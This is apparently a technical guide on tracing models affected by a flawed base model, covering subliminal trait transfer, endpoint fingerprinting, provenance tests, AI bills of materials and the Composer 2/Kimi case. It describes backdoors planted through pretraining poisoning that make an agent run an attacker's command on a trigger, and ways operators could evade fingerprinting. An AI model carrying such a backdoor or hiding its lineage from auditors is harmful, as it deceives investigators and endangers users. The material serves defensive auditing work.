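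The gap between related and unrelated models largely disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers. With this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But those probabilities include the teacher's probability for the word "bear", even when the text never mentions bears. In one pair, hardly any of the effect remained after the researchers excluded animal names from the probabilities.

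Draganov and colleagues showed in 2026 that a preference can also pass from one model family to another through ordinary prose. They used answers to everyday instructions and removed every answer that seemed to refer to the preference. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining text, and people could often spot these traces. Synthetic data from a flawed model may therefore affect an unrelated student model even after filtering, although the evidence so far is mostly about simple preferences, not security flaws.

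### Traits that pass through a judge

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a neutral student model write lists of numbers and a judge biased towards one animal choose between them. The judge and student were copies of the same Qwen model. Training on the choices shifted the student towards the judge's preferred animal, clearly for cats and lions but less so for pandas. Before training, the researchers subtracted a neutral judge's scores, which isolates the bias more cleanly than ordinary training would.

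Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, left out that subtraction and still found transfer in 17 of 48 settings. The effects were small, and in several of these settings the student's actual choice of animal hardly changed. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. Judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers also passed on some of these tendencies, which are closer than animal preferences to the flaws a disclosure might describe.

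### Where to draw the line

Cisco's definition of provenance, as Chang and colleagues describe it, includes formal distillation but currently excludes training on synthetic data alone. Cisco keeps to weight derivation because, it argues, a wider definition would produce too many false positives in audits, though it lists synthetic data among the areas it may revisit. A draft licence clause quoted in *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a thread on an open-source forum, covers both distillation and training on synthetic data if the aim is to replicate or approximate the original model. ModSleuth uses a still wider definition that includes models used as filters and judges.

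The line Cisco draws works poorly for finding affected models. Two students of the yes-or-no teacher, one trained on its probabilities and the other on its written answers, would behave almost identically, but only the first would clearly count. The line would also include a student that had probably not picked up a standard backdoor and exclude one trained on thousands of the flawed model's insecure programs.

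Counting every dependency produces too many candidates, and testing most of them would waste time. Olmo 3 Instruct has 409 models and datasets upstream of it in ModSleuth's graph, and a flaw in any of them would make it a candidate.

It is better to list models trained using the flawed model's outputs separately from its derivatives, and to choose which to test based on the kind of flaw and how they used the outputs. If the flaw is in the code that loads the model, investigators can remove models from this list unless they use the same code. If the flaw appears in ordinary outputs, models trained on large amounts of the flawed model's text should be tested first. Investigators can rule out datasets made before the flawed revision existed.

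Students that share a base with the flawed model are also worth testing early, because the subliminal learning experiments suggest they are the most likely to pick up its traits. Suppose the flaw first appeared in one fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B, and someone trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B on that fine-tune's answers. A search for the flawed model's descendants would miss the new model, because it is a sibling.

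When the dataset is public, it makes sense to search it for the flaw before testing the models, because many models may have been trained on it. If it contains insecure programs, that is a good reason to test every model that used it. A clean result is less reassuring for a sibling, since the number lists in Cloud and colleagues' experiment would also have passed.

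## Recognising a base model from its answers alone

Outsiders can't examine a private derivative's weights, but if its owner sells access, they can send it questions and study the replies. They usually do this through an API, the interface that programs use to reach a hosted model. The address where an API serves one model is called an endpoint.

An endpoint's replies can support three claims: that it serves model X, that it has changed since last week, or that its model descends from X. A fine-tune of X descends from X but is a different model. An endpoint can also change without new weights, for instance if the operator edits the system prompt. After a disclosure, the investigator mostly cares about descent, which is the hardest of the three to establish from answers.

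| Claim | Evidence | Needed from the suspect endpoint | Needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| It serves X | It gives X's answers to obscure questions | Text | Text from a trusted endpoint for X |
| It has changed | Its answers differ from its own earlier ones | Text | The earlier answers |
| It descends from X | It agrees with X more than with unrelated models | Text | Text from X and the unrelated models |
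| It descends from X | It favours passages that X saw late in training | Token probabilities, or estimates of them | X's training data, in order |

### Whether an endpoint serves a particular model

Resellers of AI models can save money by advertising an expensive model and running a cheap one. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this that uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, while a model's answers about very obscure facts vary between attempts. The test uses questions between these extremes, to which a model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, and other models often give a different one.

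The test has four steps:

1. Ask a trusted endpoint for the model to propose obscure facts with numerical answers, and turn each into a short question. One question for GPT-5.4 was the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane.
2. Ask each question several times with different prompts and settings, and keep only those that always get the same answer.
3. Ask the trusted endpoint the remaining questions again, count how often it departs from its stored answers, and calculate a 99% upper bound on that error rate.
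4. Ask the suspect endpoint the same questions. If it departs from the stored answers more often than the bound can plausibly explain, report it as different.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Fang and colleagues kept 224 questions. The trusted endpoint's answers differed from its stored ones on three of them (1.3%), which gives an upper bound of about 4.4% on its error rate. At that upper bound, an endpoint would produce 16 or more mismatches only 4% of the time, so 16 is enough to report a difference. One reseller's "Claude Sonnet 4.6" produced 30 mismatches (13.4%).

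The researchers tried every pairing of 16 commercial endpoints. They detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price band, including 12 within one model family. The test raised no false alarms in 16 retests of unchanged endpoints or in another 28 in September 2026. Even if all 44 retests were independent, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 6.6%. Once the questions exist, repeating the test costs about $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra.

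The method worked less well when the substitute model was in a higher price band than the advertised one, missing 13 of 85 such cases. GPT-4.1-nano was the advertised model in ten of those misses. A stronger model knows many of the facts at the edge of a small model's knowledge, so it gives many of the same answers.

To find affected models, an investigator would use the flawed model as the reference and look for endpoints that match it. Quantised copies matched in all nine of Fang and colleagues' tests, which helps because a quantised copy may well have kept the flaw. However, the researchers designed the test to tell endpoints apart, and a fine-tune of the flawed model may answer enough questions differently to fail it. A result of "different" therefore doesn't rule out that an endpoint's model descends from the flawed one.

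Fang and colleagues also audited 28 live endpoints on six reseller platforms and found seven inconsistent with the advertised model, six sold as Claude and one as GLM-4.7. The test can't identify what was running instead, or whether the cause was substitution or some other alteration, but price offers a clue. On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, the test flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on one. Resellers' labels are therefore an unreliable basis for counting the users of a flawed model.

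Some resellers may send only part of their traffic to a substitute. In simulations using stored answers, two rounds of questions detected a budget substitute 95% of the time if it handled at least 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models.

If a service doesn't advertise a model, the investigator has to compare it with many known models. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) ask a service questions from its own field, such as medicine, and use its replies to build further prompts for the known models. They then rank the known models by how closely their responses resemble the service's. Across 18 system prompts and 27 candidate models, the right model ranked first 80.6% of the time and in the top five 92.1% of the time.

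Coding agents, such as those in Cursor's editor, produce actions as well as text. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) recorded whether an agent checked its edits, how it recovered from a failed command, and what it did when a test contradicted its instructions. They picked the correct model out of 24 in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the agent software. When they added models for which they had no reference recordings, the balanced accuracy was about 80%. The lower figure is more relevant to private derivatives, because an outsider won't have reference recordings of them.

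### Whether an endpoint has changed

To detect a change, an investigator can compare an endpoint with its own past and needs no reference model. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, send 800 short requests every few hours and convert each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. For each prompt they compare the old replies X with the new replies Y using the energy distance

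E = 2·avg|X − Y| − avg|X − X′| − avg|Y − Y′|

The first term measures how far the new replies are from the old ones, and the other two subtract the ordinary spread within each set. If nothing has changed, E is close to zero. To judge whether a value is unusually large, the researchers mix the two sets, split them at random many times and recalculate E for each split. They also add up the evidence over successive checks, so a small but lasting change eventually shows.

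In trials on their own endpoint, researchers changed the model family, model version, serving software, quantisation and temperature (the setting that controls randomness). The first check after each change detected it, except for a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 checks to detect.

This sensitivity makes a detected change hard to interpret. In December 2025 the system flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. In November, one company's copy of Kimi-K2-0905 changed at nearly every check, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, didn't change. If a service promises to replace a flawed model on a certain day, a change detected that day could come from the new model or from new hardware, so confirming the repair requires a test for the flaw itself.

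The configuration behind a hosted model can change while its name, even a dated one, stays the same. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 observations of an identifier that OpenAI attaches to its replies to indicate the configuration used. Over two months, none of the six model names they studied, including dated snapshots, kept a stable enough configuration for a later auditor to rely on. The weights may not have changed, since the configuration includes much else, but a test result for a hosted model should include the date of the test as well as the model's name.

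Reference answers go out of date for the same reason. Fang and colleagues found that after 179 days, 10 of 11 endpoints still matched their original answers, but GLM-5's mismatch rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. An investigator should collect reference answers from a flawed hosted model before its provider withdraws it. For an open model, they can run the flawed revision themselves.

### Agreement compared with unrelated models

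Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so a derivative still gives many of the same answers as its base model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses this similarity to test whether one model was derived from another, and the test needs only the text the models output.

The investigator sends the same short random prompts to the suspect, to the flawed base and to several control models that aren't ancestors of the suspect. The prompts avoid openings such as "To be or not to", which nearly any model would continue with "be". The agreement between two models is the share of prompts on which the first tokens of their replies match.

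No fixed level of agreement proves descent, because fine-tuning can change a model a little or a lot, and unrelated models often agree too. The researchers therefore check whether the suspect agrees with the base significantly more than with any control.

Suppose a suspect model agrees with the base on 1,200 of 3,000 prompts (40%) and with the closest control on 1,050 (35%). The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.375 × 0.625 / 3,000), or 0.0125, so the gap is four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. With 500 prompts, the same gap would be 1.6 standard errors, just short of the usual 5% significance level. The full test repeats this for each control and uses the Holm–Bonferroni method to tighten the cut-offs for the number of comparisons.

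On two sets totalling over 600 Hugging Face models, the test had a precision of 90% to 95% and a recall of 80% to 90% with 3,000 prompts. On the larger set, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. Precision fell because the test detects resemblance, and with enough prompts it detects slight resemblances that have nothing to do with descent. A tiny p-value means that the suspect is almost certainly more like the base than like the controls, but it doesn't establish that the suspect descends from the base.

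The results depend heavily on the choice of controls. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on the smaller set and below 10% on the larger one, which included medical and coding models. If none of the controls is a medical model, two independent medical models can look as if one descends from the other. Including a control that descends from the base, on the other hand, makes a real link harder to detect. If the flaw began in a fine-tune, it would make sense to add its unmodified parent to the controls, because otherwise every other derivative of that parent could match.

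The figures also depend on the mix of models. In the larger set, 383 of 531 models were derivatives, and precision would be lower in a search where derivatives are rare. But these figures come from picking each model's parent from a long list. When the researchers instead named one suspected parent in advance, as an investigator could after a disclosure, precision was close to 100%.

The test suits a search through many suspect models, because the investigator can store the answers from the base and the controls and reuse them for each suspect. Choosing prompts on which the known models' answers differ most cut the number of prompts needed from 3,000 to 500. But none of the models had more than about 4 billion weights, so the results may not hold for large commercial services with long system prompts.

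*Stemma* (2026) describes another test of descent that needs only text from the suspect model. The test does need the base model's token probabilities, which anyone with the base's weights can compute. It assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect to detect the test questions or alter its replies to them.

### Traces of the training order

Two developers can train similar models on the same texts, but they will almost never use the texts in the same order, because developers normally shuffle their data. Models also retain examples from late in training better than early ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines these two facts into a test of whether one model descends from another. A palimpsest is a reused manuscript that still shows traces of earlier writing.

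The investigator takes passages x from the base's training data, notes the position t of each in the training order, and obtains the probability that the suspect gives to each passage. Some passages are easy for any model to predict, so the investigator also scores them with an unrelated reference model and calculates

s(x) = log p_suspect(x) − log p_reference(x)

The test statistic is the rank correlation between the suspect's scores for the passages (s) and the order in which the base saw them in training (t). If the suspect is independent of the base's training run, the expected correlation is zero, however similar the two models' training data is. A derivative of the base should give slightly higher scores to passages that the base saw later.

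The correlation is small even for the base model itself, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. If the correlation is 0.01, testing 10,000 passages gives a result only one standard error from zero, and it takes a million to reach ten standard errors.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families whose developers published the training order. The p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. Two fine-tunes of a small Pythia model showed no trace, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.64. Both had become much worse than their base at predicting its training text, which suggests that fine-tuning had overwritten a lot. A trace of OLMo 1.7's first pass through its data remained after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens, but finding it took 256 million tokens of queries.

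The test also exposed a probable error in the published documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped. According to the documentation, the model was trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates. But its scores showed no correlation with the order of the data in that version, and they did correlate with the order of the original dataset (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

The test requires the order of the training data, but few publishers release even the data. The publisher of a flawed base could run the test itself, or let others run it by releasing the order of one harmless part, such as the Wikipedia articles. The test also uses the model's probabilities, but many endpoints return only text. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated the probabilities from text replies and still obtained low p-values, even with a single query for each estimate.

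The test can also be run on text alone, such as posts from a suspected bot, without questioning the model. One version counts the phrases that the text shares with each part of the training data, and it needed several hundred thousand tokens to work. Another needed only a few hundred, but required repeating the last part of the base model's training on reshuffled data.

### Functional vectors and the Nemotron study

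Testing a suspect against every possible base takes a long time. A functional vector summarises a model's behaviour in a short list of numbers, so an investigator can calculate it once for each model and then look for models with similar vectors. *LLM DNA* (2025) defines such a vector mathematically, proves that it exists, and describes how to extract it from a model's behaviour without training. Among 305 models, the vectors reflected documented relationships and suggested undocumented ones.

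The paper also uses methods from evolutionary biology to arrange the models in a family tree. These methods can draw a tree from almost any set of distances, so a branch doesn't prove descent. The tree's undocumented relationships can't be checked against any record, so an investigator should treat them as leads for a pairwise test.

Chang and colleagues used NVIDIA's Nemotron models to show how well such neighbourhoods follow known ancestry. NVIDIA built some of these models on Qwen weights, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own weights. For each model, they found the 100 closest in behaviour out of 1,159 models and the 15 closest in weights out of 184, then counted the Qwen models among them.

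| Documented base weights | Mean Qwen share, by behaviour | Range | Mean Qwen share, by weights | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28.1% | 0–54% | 20.9% | 7–33% |
| NVIDIA's own | 20.4% | 1–38% | 11.9% | 7–33% |
| Llama | 3.9% | 0–18% | 0.0% | 0% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order their documented ancestry predicts. When the researchers shuffled the shares among the groups 100,000 times, at most one shuffle per method produced an order as clear. Two quite different measurements therefore detected signs of ancestry that had survived NVIDIA's further training.

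But the averages don't identify any one model's parent. By weights, the Qwen-based models and those built on NVIDIA's own weights had the same range of Qwen shares, so a model with a share of 20% could belong to either group. By behaviour, at least one Qwen-based model had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours. Even a high share wouldn't identify the parent, because the parent's siblings and other descendants are likely to be close too. If the flaw is in Qwen2.5-7B, a general resemblance to Qwen models is only a reason to test a model against that particular base.

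The behavioural method uses logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates token probabilities, so it also won't work on a service that returns only written answers.

### Why token counts failed on new models

Many APIs report how many tokens each prompt contained. If two models share a tokenizer and chat template, their counts for the same prompt should differ by a constant, such as the length of a hidden system prompt. For example, if one endpoint reports 12, 20 and 31 tokens for three texts and another reports 17, 25 and 36, the difference is always five.

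In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) tested whether this could identify models from the same family. Chen scored each pair of endpoints by the share of 30 texts that had the most common difference, then split 24 pairs in half and used the first half to choose a cut-off. In the first half, pairs from the same family scored at least 0.79 and unrelated pairs at most 0.53, so a cut-off of 0.725 classified all 12 correctly. Chen then applied the same cut-off to the second half.

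Only six of the 12 new pairs produced enough data. The other endpoints hit rate limits, left out the token counts or rejected requests because of account settings. In four of the six usable pairs, both models came from the same family, and the method recognised two of these pairs, a sensitivity of 50%. It classified both unrelated pairs correctly. With so few pairs, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 15% to 85%, but the method did not repeat its earlier perfect result.

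The first 12 pairs happened to include only families whose members had similar token counts, so testing more pairs like them wouldn't have revealed the problem. DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro scored 0.79 in the first half, while dated versions of both scored 0.43 in the second. Anyone judging a fingerprinting method should therefore look for results on models its designers didn't use to set the cut-off, preferably new kinds of model.

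Matching token counts are also evidence only of a shared tokenizer and template, which models can have without sharing weights, as StableLM and Pythia do. Chen's "same family" labels came from the models' names, which don't establish descent either. If the disclosed flaw is in the tokenizer, though, matching counts are useful evidence that a model is affected.

Chen counted the six unusable pairs as unknown rather than unrelated. An investigator should treat a service that blocks the questions the same way.

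### Other reasons for answers to match or differ

A system prompt can make one model look like two different models. Fang and colleagues ran five models under six set-ups, with different roles, temperatures and background documents. Their method raised no false alarms in 30 tests of unchanged models, while four other fingerprinting methods each raised between 6 and 29. But in a separate test, an unchanged Kimi model failed their method's check when told to give approximate answers, because the questions depend on exact numbers. A product that looks up facts on the web could fail for a similar reason.

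Serving settings cause the same kind of error. Leshin and colleagues' monitor reacts to quantisation and to new serving software, whereas Fang and colleagues' test worked on every quantised copy they tried. The monitor is better for detecting that something has changed, and the test is better for recognising the same model in a different set-up.

Shared training data can make unrelated models look related. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models with similar data can behave more alike than a base model and its derivative. Their test avoids this because it depends on the order of the training data, not its content. For tests based on agreement, the best protection is to include control models trained on similar data.

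Distillation can make a student's answers resemble its teacher's, so a match doesn't always mean shared weights. The training-order test may not settle such cases, because a student trained on the base's outputs isn't strictly independent of the base's training run.

An operator can also fake a match by tuning a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint, according to work cited by Wang and colleagues. Someone hiding a flawed base would want to avoid a match, and could add noise to the replies or filter out questions that look like a test. Nikolić and colleagues treat such evasion as outside the scope of their method. As with weight comparisons, a negative result is therefore not a good reason to rule out a service that other evidence links to the flawed base.

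## Private fine-tunes, hosted services and models inside products

An outsider can query a service and learn that it resembles a flawed base model, but the people who built it can look up which model they started from. This is also true of other derivatives that a search of public hubs misses, so after a disclosure it helps to know who has the record and how to get it.

| Where the derivative is | What an outsider can get | Who knows the parent | How to get the evidence |
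|---|---|---|---|
| Inside an organisation | Usually nothing | The team that trained it, and any fine-tuning service it used | Notices with file checksums, contracts, audits |
| Behind a hosted service | Replies and network traffic | The operator, its hosting firm, sometimes the base's publisher | Contracts, licence terms, questions to the host |
| In an app or device | Often the weight file itself | The app's developer or the device maker | Unpacking the app, or asking the maker |

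### Weights that stay inside an organisation

A bank that fine-tunes an open model to sort complaints has no reason to upload the result, so nobody outside the bank knows it exists. Occasionally a document reveals such a model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes how the company tested its training method on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open coding model from Alibaba, while developing Composer 2. Cursor trained three versions with different amounts of computing power, then trained each further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. All three could have inherited any flaw in the original Qwen model.

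Models like these are becoming easier to make. *Mobile AI Factory* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 5, builds a small fine-tuned and quantised model for a particular task and phone. Its models beat two frontier models on five of ten tasks and matched them on three. The agent tries models of several sizes, and the best set-up differed from phone to phone. One project could therefore produce derivatives of several bases, and the team might have to read the agent's logs to find out which bases it used.

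A notice to such a team should list the checksums of the flawed files so the team can check them against any copy of the base model it still has on disk or in a backup. If the team has no copy and no training script that names the base, it can run the weight tests itself and report only the result.

Some organisations fine-tune through a commercial service, where the customer picks a base model from a menu and uploads training examples. Every job therefore specifies its base. If the service keeps its job records, it could find every customer model made from a flawed base with one database query and warn those customers without telling anyone else who they are.

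A company that only rents out computing power may have no such list. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes Google Colab, AWS SageMaker and Kaggle Notebooks, three popular places to train models, as having no built-in support for tracking provenance. In that case, the evidence is in the customer's own scripts.

### How Composer 2's parent became known

Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 as its own model, and the announcement didn't mention a base. According to VentureBeat, a developer who goes by Fynn found one within hours. Fynn sent the editor's traffic through a debug proxy, a program that displays each request on its way to the server. One request contained the name of the model it was meant for:

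`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

Anysphere makes Cursor. The next part pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, and Fynn took "rl" to mean reinforcement learning. The "0317" may mean 17 March. Cursor's previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, confirmed the link the same day. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start and promised to do so with the next model. Willison (2026) reproduces Moonshot's reply of 20 March, which congratulated Cursor and said that it used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's technical report later named Kimi K2.5, and Rush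 thanked the team behind it in *A technical report on Composer 2*.

Accounts of the discovery differ. The Decoder credits Moonshot employees who examined the model, while VentureBeat credits Fynn. Both accounts fit the sequence in cozypet's personal blog post, *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, which says that Moonshot's head of pretraining, Yulun Du, checked Composer 2's tokenizer after Fynn's post and found it identical to Kimi's. So the tokenizer check, the nearest thing to a fingerprint, happened when people already knew which model to compare. A matching tokenizer alone would have been weak evidence.

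The label was also weak evidence until Cursor confirmed it, because a developer can give a model any name. It didn't show which revision of Kimi K2.5 Cursor had used. Fynn found the label only by luck. If Cursor had renamed the model or kept the earlier block in place, outsiders would have had only Composer 2's answers as evidence.

Fireworks AI, the hosting company, must have known the base model before Composer 2 launched. In its published account of the project, Fireworks names Kimi 2.5 as the base. Its systems ran the practice coding sessions for Composer 2's reinforcement learning across three or four clusters of machines and kept those clusters supplied with the latest weights. If someone had disclosed a flaw in Kimi K2.5 on launch day, asking Fireworks which products used it could have identified one with over a million daily users that no hub search would have found.

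Investigators have to ask the right person, though. According to cozypet, Du, the head of pretraining, publicly asked why Cursor wasn't paying Moonshot any fees, although Moonshot's official statement described a commercial arrangement. If that account is right, Du didn't know about a customer the company had authorised. An investigator who asked only the research team whether Cursor used Kimi might have got the wrong answer.

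Composer 2 would still have been only a candidate in such a search. Robinson said that about a quarter of the work came from the Kimi base. According to VentureBeat, he meant a quarter of the total computing power; according to The Decoder, he meant a quarter of the pretraining. We can't infer from either figure how much of a flaw would survive. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computing power to generate attempts, so it may change the weights less than its share of the computing power suggests.

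Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026, built on the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2, according to handyai (2026) in *Model Drop*. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* also describes Cursor starting again from Kimi's open weights. Despite its name, Composer 2.5 is therefore a sibling of Composer 2, not a descendant. A flaw in Kimi K2.5 could affect both models. A flaw that first appeared in Composer 2's training would not have passed to Composer 2.5 through the weights, although both could have it if Cursor reused the training data.

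### Models inside apps and devices

An app that runs a model on the phone has to store the weights there, so a determined outsider can often get the file. An Android app is a compressed archive that anyone can unpack and search for model files. If the app downloads the model on first use, the investigator can capture the file during the download. The investigator then compares the file's checksum with those of known models. If nothing matches, the investigator compares the file's structure and weights with those of public models.

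Before language models were common on phones, *Robustness of on-device Models* (Huang et al., 2021) searched 62,822 Android apps and found 267 models in TFLite, Google's format for running models on phones. Of the 85 left after excluding 182 identical models, 52 (61%) were more than 80% similar in structure to models on TensorFlow Hub, Google's model hub at the time.

Similar structure doesn't prove that one model descends from another, but it was enough to help an attacker. Attacks succeeded more than three times as often when the researchers knew which public model a fine-tuned model came from. A published list of apps and their base models would help attackers in the same way, which is a good reason to tell the developers before publishing one.

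More recent work describes language models on phones, mostly from the developer's side. *Menta* (2025) describes a model for mental health assessment that its makers fine-tuned, quantised to 4 bits and ran inside an iPhone app. The 2.33 GB file is in GGUF format, which modelDNA can read, so an investigator who extracted a file like this could compare it with a flawed base in the usual way.

An app's source code is a less reliable guide to the models it uses than the file it installs. *Less Is More* (2026), by the developers of a mobile app, lists seven models that appeared in the app's code. The developers ran only three, and the finished app offered two, Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen3 0.6B. They had added four of the other five as options and removed them the same day. Searching the code's history for model names would have produced five false leads.

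*LLMs in Mobile Apps* (2025) is broader, covering 149 Android apps that have a language-model component. But all of them have public code on GitHub, and models are hardest to trace in apps without it. Huang and colleagues' survey is too old to help, so the number of closed-source apps that contain a derivative of, say, Qwen3 0.6B is unknown.

Extraction may fail if the developer has encrypted the weights, and a car or a camera may be much harder to open up than an Android app. Some apps use a model that the phone's maker installed with the operating system. These apps have no weights to extract, so the investigator should ask the phone's maker about the model. The investigator should also note the app's version, since a developer may have changed the model in an update that some users never installed.

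### What an AI bill of materials records

When someone discloses a flaw in a software component, companies can already check whether they use it by searching a software bill of materials, which lists the parts of a program. An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, adds models and datasets to the list. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can both record a model's parent.

In CycloneDX, the parent goes in the `ancestors` list of a section called `pedigree`. CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* gives the example of a text-to-speech model, version 2.0, whose ancestor is "base-phoneme-model", version 0.9.0. The entry also links to the ancestor's own bill of materials, so a reader can follow the chain further up. According to mix_sbom's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.Pedigree*, the section can also hold descendants, commits, patches and notes, and can describe a variant whose exact relation to the original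 is unknown. A separate field can record how the maker tuned the model, using standard names from CycloneDX's list, such as `lora`.

SPDX instead uses a relationship between two entries, which can show that one model is the ancestor or descendant of another. Its AI profile requires a licence for every model package, but a record can meet that requirement without naming a parent model.

A name and version number don't identify the exact revision, so the ancestor's entry should also include a commit hash and checksums of the weight files. CycloneDX allows this, since each ancestor is a full component entry, but its official example doesn't do it.

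In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published their own voluntary list of what an AIBOM should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) includes separate elements for a model's version and the hash of its files, and suggests commit hashes as one kind of identifier. But lineage has no separate element and goes in the model's description, along with its capabilities and limitations. That description could be as vague as "a fine-tune of Qwen", which would leave an investigator with hundreds of possible parents.

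### How many suppliers keep one, and how good they are

Most of the evidence on adoption is the judgement of people who work in the field. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, say practical use is at an early stage, though they know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AIBOMs internally. *AIBoMGen* attributes slow adoption to low awareness, immature tools, the manual work of keeping records current, and formats that don't always work together.

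There is better evidence on what an AIBOM contains when software creates it from a public model page. Erfan and colleagues generated AIBOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, using a generator from the software security organisation OWASP. The generator scores each AIBOM out of 100 for completeness. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7.

These scores are hard to use in a search for a flaw, because the fields that Erfan and colleagues report on don't include the parent model. A bill could get the top score without this entry, which is the one an investigator needs. Filled-in fields can also be uninformative. Nearly every bill had a description, but only 211 of those descriptions (0.2%) contained more than placeholder text.

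The generator may have caused some of the gaps. None of the 97,940 bills had an entry for intended use, though some uploaders had probably written about it. The generator could also leave out a parent that is named on the model's page. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the uploader was careless, and an investigator should read the original page too. Erfan and colleagues also had no access to companies' private model collections, where an AIBOM would be most useful because there is no public page to read.

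### How an accurate inventory can repeat an omission

Suppose a supplier fine-tunes a public model called MedChat and sells the result to a hospital. MedChat's maker built it from a flawed base model but left the parent field blank. The supplier correctly lists MedChat as its product's ancestor, and the hospital copies that entry into its own inventory. Searching either inventory for the flawed base finds nothing. The agreement between the two inventories is no extra evidence that the product is unaffected, because both depend on the same blank field.

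A search for the flawed base could often miss companies that recorded which model they started from, because that model may have no recorded parent. In the hand check of popular text models, 31% of derivatives had none. At that rate, if 100 companies each built on a different direct derivative of the base and recorded it correctly, the search would find only about 69 of them.

A checksum of MedChat's files would limit the damage if the supplier doesn't know where MedChat came from. Outsiders can compare MedChat's weights with those of the flawed base and, if they find the link, publish MedChat's checksum as well. The supplier and the hospital can then search for that checksum. This works only if MedChat's weights are still available, so a supplier should keep a copy of whatever it builds on.

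Customers of a hosted model such as Composer 2 can't record its checksum because they don't have the file. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tells authors to write "unknown" in that case. On launch day, a Cursor customer could have filled in every field truthfully without mentioning Kimi.

Friedman and Leiserson expect this problem to persist because many of the largest developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. They recommend that an inventory list missing information as a known unknown instead of leaving it out. That would help an investigator after a disclosure distinguish between models trained from scratch and models whose origin nobody had checked.

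They also propose using contracts and government purchasing rules to make suppliers track their components and answer questions about them, without waiting for an agreed format. The payment card industry already requires an inventory of software components in this way. If a base model turned out to be flawed, a customer could ask the supplier whether any product uses weights derived from files with certain checksums. The supplier could answer without naming the base models of all its other products, so it would have less reason to refuse on grounds of secrecy.

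The customer would still depend on the supplier's word. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certification could discourage lying, but none of these would help with an honest mistake. A supplier that had built on MedChat, for example, would sincerely answer no. The contract should therefore require the supplier to identify any ancestors it couldn't trace, and products built on those should stay on the list of candidates until someone compares the weights or tests for the flaw.

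## Testing a candidate for the flaw itself

Records, weight comparisons and answers can identify a model as a candidate, but only a test for the flaw can show that it is affected. Some flaws are easy to test for, such as a wrong line in a chat template, which the tester can look for in the candidate's files. A flaw in the weights is harder to test for because a model's replies vary from run to run and the flaw may appear in only a few of them.

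### Building a reproducer

A disclosure usually describes a flaw in words and gives a few examples. To test other models, someone has to turn it into a reproducer, a fixed set of inputs and a scoring rule that makes the flaw appear. The work has five steps:

1. Fix the prompts, the system prompt and the sampling settings. If the flaw has a trigger, write a second set of prompts that differs only in lacking it.
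2. Write a rule that decides from a reply whether the flaw appeared, and decide how to count refusals and empty replies.
3. Run the prompts many times on the flawed revision. This is the positive control. If the flaw doesn't appear here, its absence from a candidate means nothing.
4. Run them on an unrelated model, the negative control. If the flaw appears there just as often, the reproducer is measuring a weakness that many models share.
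5. Run them on the candidate with the same settings.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch and turned them into agents that type commands into a computer. Some had a backdoor from their pretraining data, which made the agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. The controls were unusually clean. Models without the backdoor never produced the command, even with the trigger present, and backdoored models produced it in at most 0.06% of runs without the trigger. With a reproducer like this, even one or two hits on a candidate are strong evidence that it has the flaw.

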